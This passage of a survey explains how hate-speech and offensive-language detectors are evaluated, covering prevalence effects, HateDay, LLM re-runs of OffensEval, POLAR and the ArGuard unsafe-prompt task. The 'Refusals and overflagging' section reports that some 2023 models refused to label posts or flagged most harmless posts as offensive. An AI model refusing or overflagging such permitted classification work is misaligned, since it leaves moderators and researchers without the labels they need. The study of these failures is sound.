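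The measure covers only identities that a comment mentions, so it cannot detect unfairness to people who write in a particular dialect. AUC also does not change with the share of comments that are toxic, even though that share matters a great deal to a moderator.

### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a detector finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With prevalence as the share of all posts that are hateful, its precision is:

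precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Here is what happens to the same detector on 1,000 posts:

| Hateful posts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 (HatEval's test set) | 336 | 58 | 85% | 0.85 |
| 100 (HatEval before balancing) | 80 | 90 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.54 |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. When hate is rare, there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake. At a prevalence of 1%, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8% for half its flags to be correct.

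Basile and colleagues say they over-represented hateful tweets to make the two classes more balanced. About 10% of the tweets they had annotated were hateful, which was high for Twitter because they had searched where they expected hate. Random sampling would have been less practical. If 1% of tweets were hateful, the organisers would have had to label about 126,000 random tweets to find the 1,260 hateful ones in the English test set. A random sample of 3,000 would have contained only about 30 hateful tweets, hardly enough to tell good systems from bad ones.

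Balancing a test set doesn't affect a ranking by recall, and a reader who knows a system's recall and false positive rate can calculate its precision at any prevalence. However, the calculation assumes that the harmless posts in the test are like those on the site. HatEval's harmless tweets often contained words such as "bitch" or "refugee", so a detector should make fewer false alarms on ordinary tweets, but the only sure way to check is to label some.

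### A representative day on Twitter

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common.

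The researchers scored public detectors by average precision. They sorted the tweets from the highest score to the lowest, worked out the precision at each hateful tweet, and averaged the results. If the only two hateful tweets are first and fourth on the list, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%.

Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. These are some of the results for the detector that did best on each random sample:

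| Sample | Hateful tweets | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |

Part of this fall comes from the difference in how common hateful posts are. A detector that sorts posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful, about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on the random tweets. The 9.4% on the random tweets is therefore far better than chance, and the 87.2% on HateCheck is only about 18 points above it. The fall is good evidence that results on research datasets are misleading about how useful a detector would be, but weaker evidence that detectors are worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones on Twitter.

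Prevalence doesn't fully explain the scores, though. The Nigerian sample had a smaller share of hateful tweets than the German sample but a much higher score. Its best detector was trained on labels based partly on the same definition and instructions that Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators, so it was trained to detect much the same thing they labelled.

The detectors also had trouble with the many tweets that were rude but not hateful. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector rated most hateful in each sample were merely offensive. Others quoted someone else's hateful remarks, and HateCheck had also found detectors to be weak at handling such quotations.

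Detectors also had difficulty with political hate. The HateDay annotators counted tweets such as "Greens are vermin" as hateful, and political hate made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German, but few research datasets focus on it. Across the twelve samples, detectors did better where the targets covered by research datasets were closer to the targets of hate on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Performance had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data. These results rest on only twelve samples, and some of the effect may again come from definitions, since many detectors were trained on labels that don't treat political groups as possible targets of hate speech.

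Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public detectors make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically, and they calculate how much human review would be needed instead. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. For English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day, and only about 3% of those would be hateful. If moderators read 1% of all tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

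These figures are rough because the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets and all the data came from one platform on one day. Large platforms' own systems may do considerably better, since they can also use private detectors, user reports and account information, but the platforms publish too little for outsiders to tell.

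## How well do large language models do on these tasks?

Fine-tuned large language models now win many of these competitions. Models that work from instructions alone usually score lower, although they can do better when the training posts don't represent the test posts well.

You can use a language model as a detector by prompting it or fine-tuning it. A prompt contains the post, a question such as "Is this comment offensive?" and often a definition. Zero-shot prompting gives the model nothing else, while few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

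Fine-tuning updates a model's weights by training it on the competition's labelled posts. The model can learn annotators' habits that aren't in any definition, such as how they treated friendly swearing. Many teams reduce the computing resources this takes by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights.

### The 2023 re-run of OffensEval

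For their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues prompted six open models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, to label OffensEval's test tweets. The prompt began with a definition of offensive language close to OffensEval's, covering profanity and any targeted offence, veiled or direct. It then asked for a one-word answer and ended with "The comment is" for the model to complete.

| Macro-F1 | 2019 tweets | 2020 English tweets |
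|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.793 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 0.874 |
| Falcon | 0.648 | 0.734 |
| MPT | 0.547 | 0.736 |
| T0 | 0.430 | 0.397 |
| RedPajama | 0.267 | 0.375 |
| Always "not offensive" | 0.42 | 0.42 |

None of the six beat the winners. RedPajama scored below a program that gives every tweet the same answer on both tests, and T0 was only one point above that program on the 2019 tweets and below it on the 2020 ones. (The 2020 tweets were easier, so the rise from one column to the other is not progress.)

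Flan-T5 was the only one of the six that could handle any of OffensEval's other languages, but it scored far below the winners: 0.530 against 0.902 in Arabic, 0.532 against 0.852 in Greek, and 0.451 against 0.826 in Turkish. Labelling every Turkish tweet "not offensive" would have scored 0.444.

Zampieri and colleagues also tried hateBERT and fBERT, two versions of BERT adapted to abusive language, without fine-tuning them on OffensEval's labels. They gave each tweet the label whose name had the closer vector to the tweet's own. On the 2019 tweets, hateBERT scored 0.507 and fBERT scored 0.329. BERT models normally need fine-tuning on labelled posts before they can classify anything, so these scores, which the researchers called surprising, are weak evidence of how well the two models can detect offensive language.

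These results are now history. Much stronger models have long since replaced all six.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

Published results on the official OffensEval, HatEval or EDOS test sets are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026. Most comparisons use smaller or older models, so they are better evidence about the two methods than about the limits of current AI.

HatEval gives the most instructive comparison, because its English training tweets were so misleading. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, prompted Flan-T5 to classify posts as "respectful" or "toxic". They compared it with a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa from a 2021 study by Nozza, whose set-up they followed:

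| Macro-F1 | Flan-T5, prompted | XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval, English | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HatEval, Spanish | 0.626 | 0.752 |
| Two Italian competitions | 0.573 | 0.804 |

If these are the official test tweets, as XLM-RoBERTa's low English score suggests, Flan-T5, a prompted model from 2022, did as well as the English winner, which scored 0.651. Flan-T5 was not trained on HatEval's training tweets, so they could not skew its predictions. Fine-tuning scored 13 points higher than prompting in Spanish and 23 points higher in Italian.

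In a separate comparison on eight English datasets, a fine-tuned RoBERTa beat Flan-T5 on five. On HatEval, RoBERTa scored 0.710, higher than any English entry in the competition. However, the researchers probably re-split all 13,000 tweets into new training and test sets, which would have removed the competition's mismatch between training and test data. The score may therefore not be comparable with those from the competition.

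Small models can still do badly on HatEval. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reports an F1 of 49.5% for the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion weights, before any training on the task. Training on human labels from seven datasets raised the score only to 51.5%. Adding labels from an ensemble of language models raised it to 66.2%.

Results in other languages mostly favour fine-tuning:

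- In African languages, *AfriHate* (2025) gives GPT-4o an F1 of 61.9% with no examples and 70.8% with twenty. It generally did worse than a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned, but it recognised hate far better in a few languages, by 46 points in Yoruba.
- In Danish, *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that prompted models could beat fine-tuned BERT models, by 0.45 to 0.39 in one condition and 0.42 to 0.35 in another. Fine-tuning the language models helped much more. On a balanced test, the best score rose from 0.68 with prompting to 0.84 with a fine-tuned Gemma model.
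- In text that mixes English with Urdu in Latin script, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025) reports an F1 of 91.5% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 and 85.4% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

Larger models therefore seem to benefit from training on labelled posts, just as BERT did. The span experiments in TRuST fit this pattern, since a fine-tuned SpanBERT marked toxic words better than GPT-4o did from instructions.

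A prompt can also do more than ask for a verdict. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, studied abuse without any abusive words, such as "You are truly the best at doing nothing." Besides asking models directly whether a sentence was abusive, they broke the decision into simpler questions. For sentences about Jews, Muslims, women or gay people, they asked:

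1. Does the sentence make a general claim, or does it report a single event?
2. Does it present the group as wrongdoers?
3. Does it present the group as going against what most people value?

Under a short rule, a sentence counted as abusive if it made a general claim and the answer to either of the other questions was yes. On this and two other datasets of implicit abuse, classifiers that used the answers of advanced models such as GPT-4 beat the best earlier results and came close to human performance. Most older systems had failed to detect implicit abuse, so this is one of the clearer advances from language models. However, the sentences came without context, and in two of the three datasets crowd workers had written them on request.

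### Polarisation in 22 languages

The largest recent test of language models on a related problem is POLAR, the SemEval-2026 task on online polarisation. Polarisation overlaps with toxicity but is not the same. "You're an idiot" is toxic but does not set one social group against another, while a calm sentence denying a group's suffering may be polarising without containing a rude word.

Naseem and colleagues collected 110,656 texts from social media, news sites and forums, covering wars, elections, migration and other disputes. The competition had three sub-tasks:

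1. Is the text polarised?
2. Along which lines: political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other?
3. In what form: stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy, or invalidation (dismissing a group's experience)?

A text could have several types and several forms. The third sub-task covered 18 of the 22 languages. The organisers report over 1,000 participants, but that total combines sign-ups for three separate contests, so it probably counts many people more than once. The final results include 67 teams.

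This table shows the best macro-F1 for half of the languages. The baseline is LaBSE, an older multilingual model that the organisers fine-tuned for each language.

| Language | Annotators' agreement | Polarised? Baseline | Polarised? Best entry | Which type? Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.844 |
| Nepali | 0.79 | 0.883 | 0.924 | 0.810 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.465 |
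| Burmese | 0.13 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.736 |
| Bengali | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.422 |
| Persian | 0.78 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.644 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.773 | 0.825 | 0.532 |
| Urdu | 0.29 or 0.70 | 0.742 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| Khmer | 0.83 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.705 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.686 | 0.761 | 0.620 |
| Italian | 0.39 | 0.564 | 0.730 | 0.551 |

In most of the other languages, the best score on the first sub-task was between 0.80 and 0.85. The best Burmese entry scored 0.891, although Naseem and colleagues list Burmese among the weak languages, with Khmer, Italian and German.

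The agreement figures are not all comparable, because most are Fleiss's kappas but the German figure is Krippendorff's alpha. The organisers give two figures for Urdu, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.29 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Agreement also predicted the scores poorly. Khmer had the highest agreement and one of the lowest scores, and Burmese had the reverse.

UTokyo Tsuruoka Lab, one of the two leading teams on the first sub-task, came first in eight languages by fine-tuning the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The team had the model answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. NYCU-NLP combined Gemma 3 with two other open models, Mistral Small and Phi-4.

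The advantage over LaBSE was 17 points in Italian, 5 in English and less than 2 in Telugu, and in Persian the winner only equalled the baseline. Naseem and colleagues suggest that models may lack knowledge of local politics and culture in the weaker languages. Method also mattered. UTokyo came 25th in Italian, while *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Macko, Debnath and Simko, 2026) describes the entry that won in Italian by almost six points. It was also a fine-tuned language model, but the team had added altered copies of the training texts, some in capitals or lower case and some with letters swapped for look-alike characters.

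Scores fell on the finer sub-tasks, as they had in OffensEval and EDOS. In Bengali, the best entry scored 0.863 on whether a text was polarised, 0.422 on the type of polarisation and 0.281 on its form. Performance on the same type also differed widely between languages. On average, systems recognised 91% of religious polarisation in Hindi but 37% in Telugu.

In the third sub-task, by contrast, the team SMASH came first in nine of the 18 languages with a combination of BERT-style models, while NYCU-NLP won seven with much larger language models. SMASH set a separate cut-off for each label in each language, which helps when some labels are rare.

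### Refusals and overflagging

A fine-tuned classifier always returns one of the labels. A prompted model can write anything, including a refusal to discuss the post. Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I’m just an AI*, asked sixteen models whether 4,347 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites were offensive, using three versions of the prompt. These are averages for five of them:

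| Model | Offensive posts it called offensive | Harmless posts it called harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 86% |
| Vicuna 33B | 92% | 15% |
| Falcon 40B | 88% | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 17% |

Vicuna and Falcon flagged most of the harmless posts, while nearly 80% of Llama 2's replies gave no usable answer. Across the models, unusable replies included refusals, answers that chose both options, and remarks that the post was not real. Dönmez and colleagues also found that the models relied too much on swear words and missed stereotypes, much as earlier detectors had.

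All sixteen models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates don't show how often current models refuse. Researchers still have to decide how to score responses that give no clear label, and they have done so in at least three ways. Dönmez and colleagues counted a non-answer as a mistake, which gave Llama 2 13B an F1 of 0.16, although the model was right more than three-quarters of the time when it chose a label. The Danish study calculated its corrected scores only from answers in the requested format and reported the number of those answers separately. Jaremko and colleagues replaced the rare unclear answers with the label the model gave most often. A model that refuses often could score very badly under one rule and quite well under another, so scores should be reported with the refusal rate.

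Prompting can also take away a moderator's control over how many posts are flagged. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers by average precision, which requires a score for each post. GPT-5.1 gave only a class, so the researchers measured its precision and recall instead. A moderator can catch more hate by lowering a classifier's cut-off score, but can't do this when a model gives only a class.

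### Test posts in the training data

OffensEval's test tweets and labels have been online for years, so they may be in the web text used to train large language models. A model trained on the tweets together with their labels may partly reproduce the labels from memory. Training on the tweets alone would help it much less.

Zampieri and colleagues wanted to check whether the models had already seen the test data, but concluded that nobody could know because most developers say very little about their training data. Dönmez and colleagues also could not establish whether the GPT models had seen their test posts. Neither study measured how much prior exposure would raise a score, so its effect on these tasks is unknown.

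Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out that Flan-T5's developers had already trained it to detect toxic language. That probably explains much of its lead over the other models in the OffensEval re-run. Although its prompts contained no examples, this earlier training means its scores don't show what a model can do from a definition alone.

A new competition with hidden labels reduces the risk that a model was trained on the answers, but may not remove it. For Burmese, Polish and Chinese, POLAR's organisers relabelled posts from existing datasets of toxic or hateful language. A model's training data could have included those posts with their old labels, which would be useful hints. Chinese and Burmese had two of the highest scores. The old labels could explain this, but posts collected for research on hate may also be easier to classify.

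### The definition in the prompt

A fine-tuned model learns its annotators' definition of offensive language. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* reports that a model trained on OLID scored 0.795 on OLID's test tweets but 0.431 on another English dataset. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differing definitions, since the other dataset also counts indirect discrimination without swear words. Someone who prompts a model instead of fine-tuning it can rewrite the definition in the prompt within a minute.

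But small changes of wording can have large effects. In another experiment, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had BERT and similar models complete the phrase "This text is" with one of two words:

| Choice of words | F1, harmless posts | F1, hateful posts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" or "hateful" | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| "positive" or "offensive" | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Replacing "hateful" with "offensive" in the prompt shifted the balance between the classes but barely changed macro-F1. The effect may be smaller for newer models, which follow instructions far better. They still have no access to unwritten conventions, and when a prompted model's output differs from the gold label, the prompt, the label or the model may be wrong.

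### Judging what people send to a language model

Some competitions now also cover messages to language models. A prompt can be harmful without being toxic, such as a polite request for help sending anonymous threats to a colleague. Asking whether an unwanted touch on a bus counts as harassment is safe, even though the subject is ugly.

*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic memes and prompts. According to ACL's *ArGuard 2026 Shared Task at ArabicNLP 2026* (2026), teams had from 1 to 6 August to run their systems on the test data. Thirty-five teams took part.

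| Sub-task | Test items | Baseline macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meme hateful? | 500 | 0.678 | 0.823 |
| Which of ten finer labels fit the meme? | 500 | 0.295 | 0.419 |
| Is the prompt unsafe? | 7,809 | 0.592 | 0.984 |
| Which of seven kinds of harm does it involve? | 5,979 | 0.687 | 0.790 |

The best entry on hateful memes combined 22 models, 18 of them versions of Qwen3-VL, which processes pictures and text together. The Qwen3-VL models scored eight points higher than the team's text-only models. Yet several systems that used only the words in the meme beat others that added a separate image model, so the text contained much of the evidence. The score on the finer labels was low partly because those labels were rare. "Exclusion" had ten training memes and three test memes, but counted for a tenth of the final score.

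The score of 0.984 on unsafe prompts depended heavily on extra data. About 80% of the original training prompts were unsafe, compared with 49% of the test prompts. Those training prompts all came from one dataset, while the test set also drew on a second, AraSafe. In *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) fine-tuned Jais, a language model built for Arabic, and added 7,607 safe prompts from AraSafe to the training data. The rules allowed this, and the team removed any prompts that were also in the test set.

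Without the added prompts, the same system scored 0.624. It flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts as unsafe, although only 3,851 were. Adding the prompts corrected the balance of the training data, but it also taught the system what safe prompts from AraSafe look like. The winning score is therefore good evidence of how well the system handles prompts from these two sources, but weaker evidence of how well it would handle prompts from a third. Alam and colleagues note that language models prompted without examples also handled the change well, as expected of systems that had not learned from the unbalanced data.

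Khairallah and Zubiaga also won the sub-task on kinds of harm, where their weakest class was bullying. Their system found only 44% of the bullying prompts, which they attribute to overlap with harassment and harm to others. The labelling may also explain this result, because the organisers converted AraSafe's "illegal activities" category to "bullying" when they merged the two datasets. They say some of these conversions were inexact and caused a small number of errors.

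The organisers' counts suggest that the number was not so small. They list 476 AraSafe prompts under "bullying", which would be more than half of the 908 bullying prompts in the test set. The winning system missed about 506 prompts. These counts should be treated with some caution, because the organisers also list more safe AraSafe prompts than the test set has safe prompts in total. A system that correctly classified a question about an illegal activity as something other than bullying would have lost points. Rescoring the entries without the converted prompts would show how much of the gap between 0.790 and a perfect score comes from the labels.
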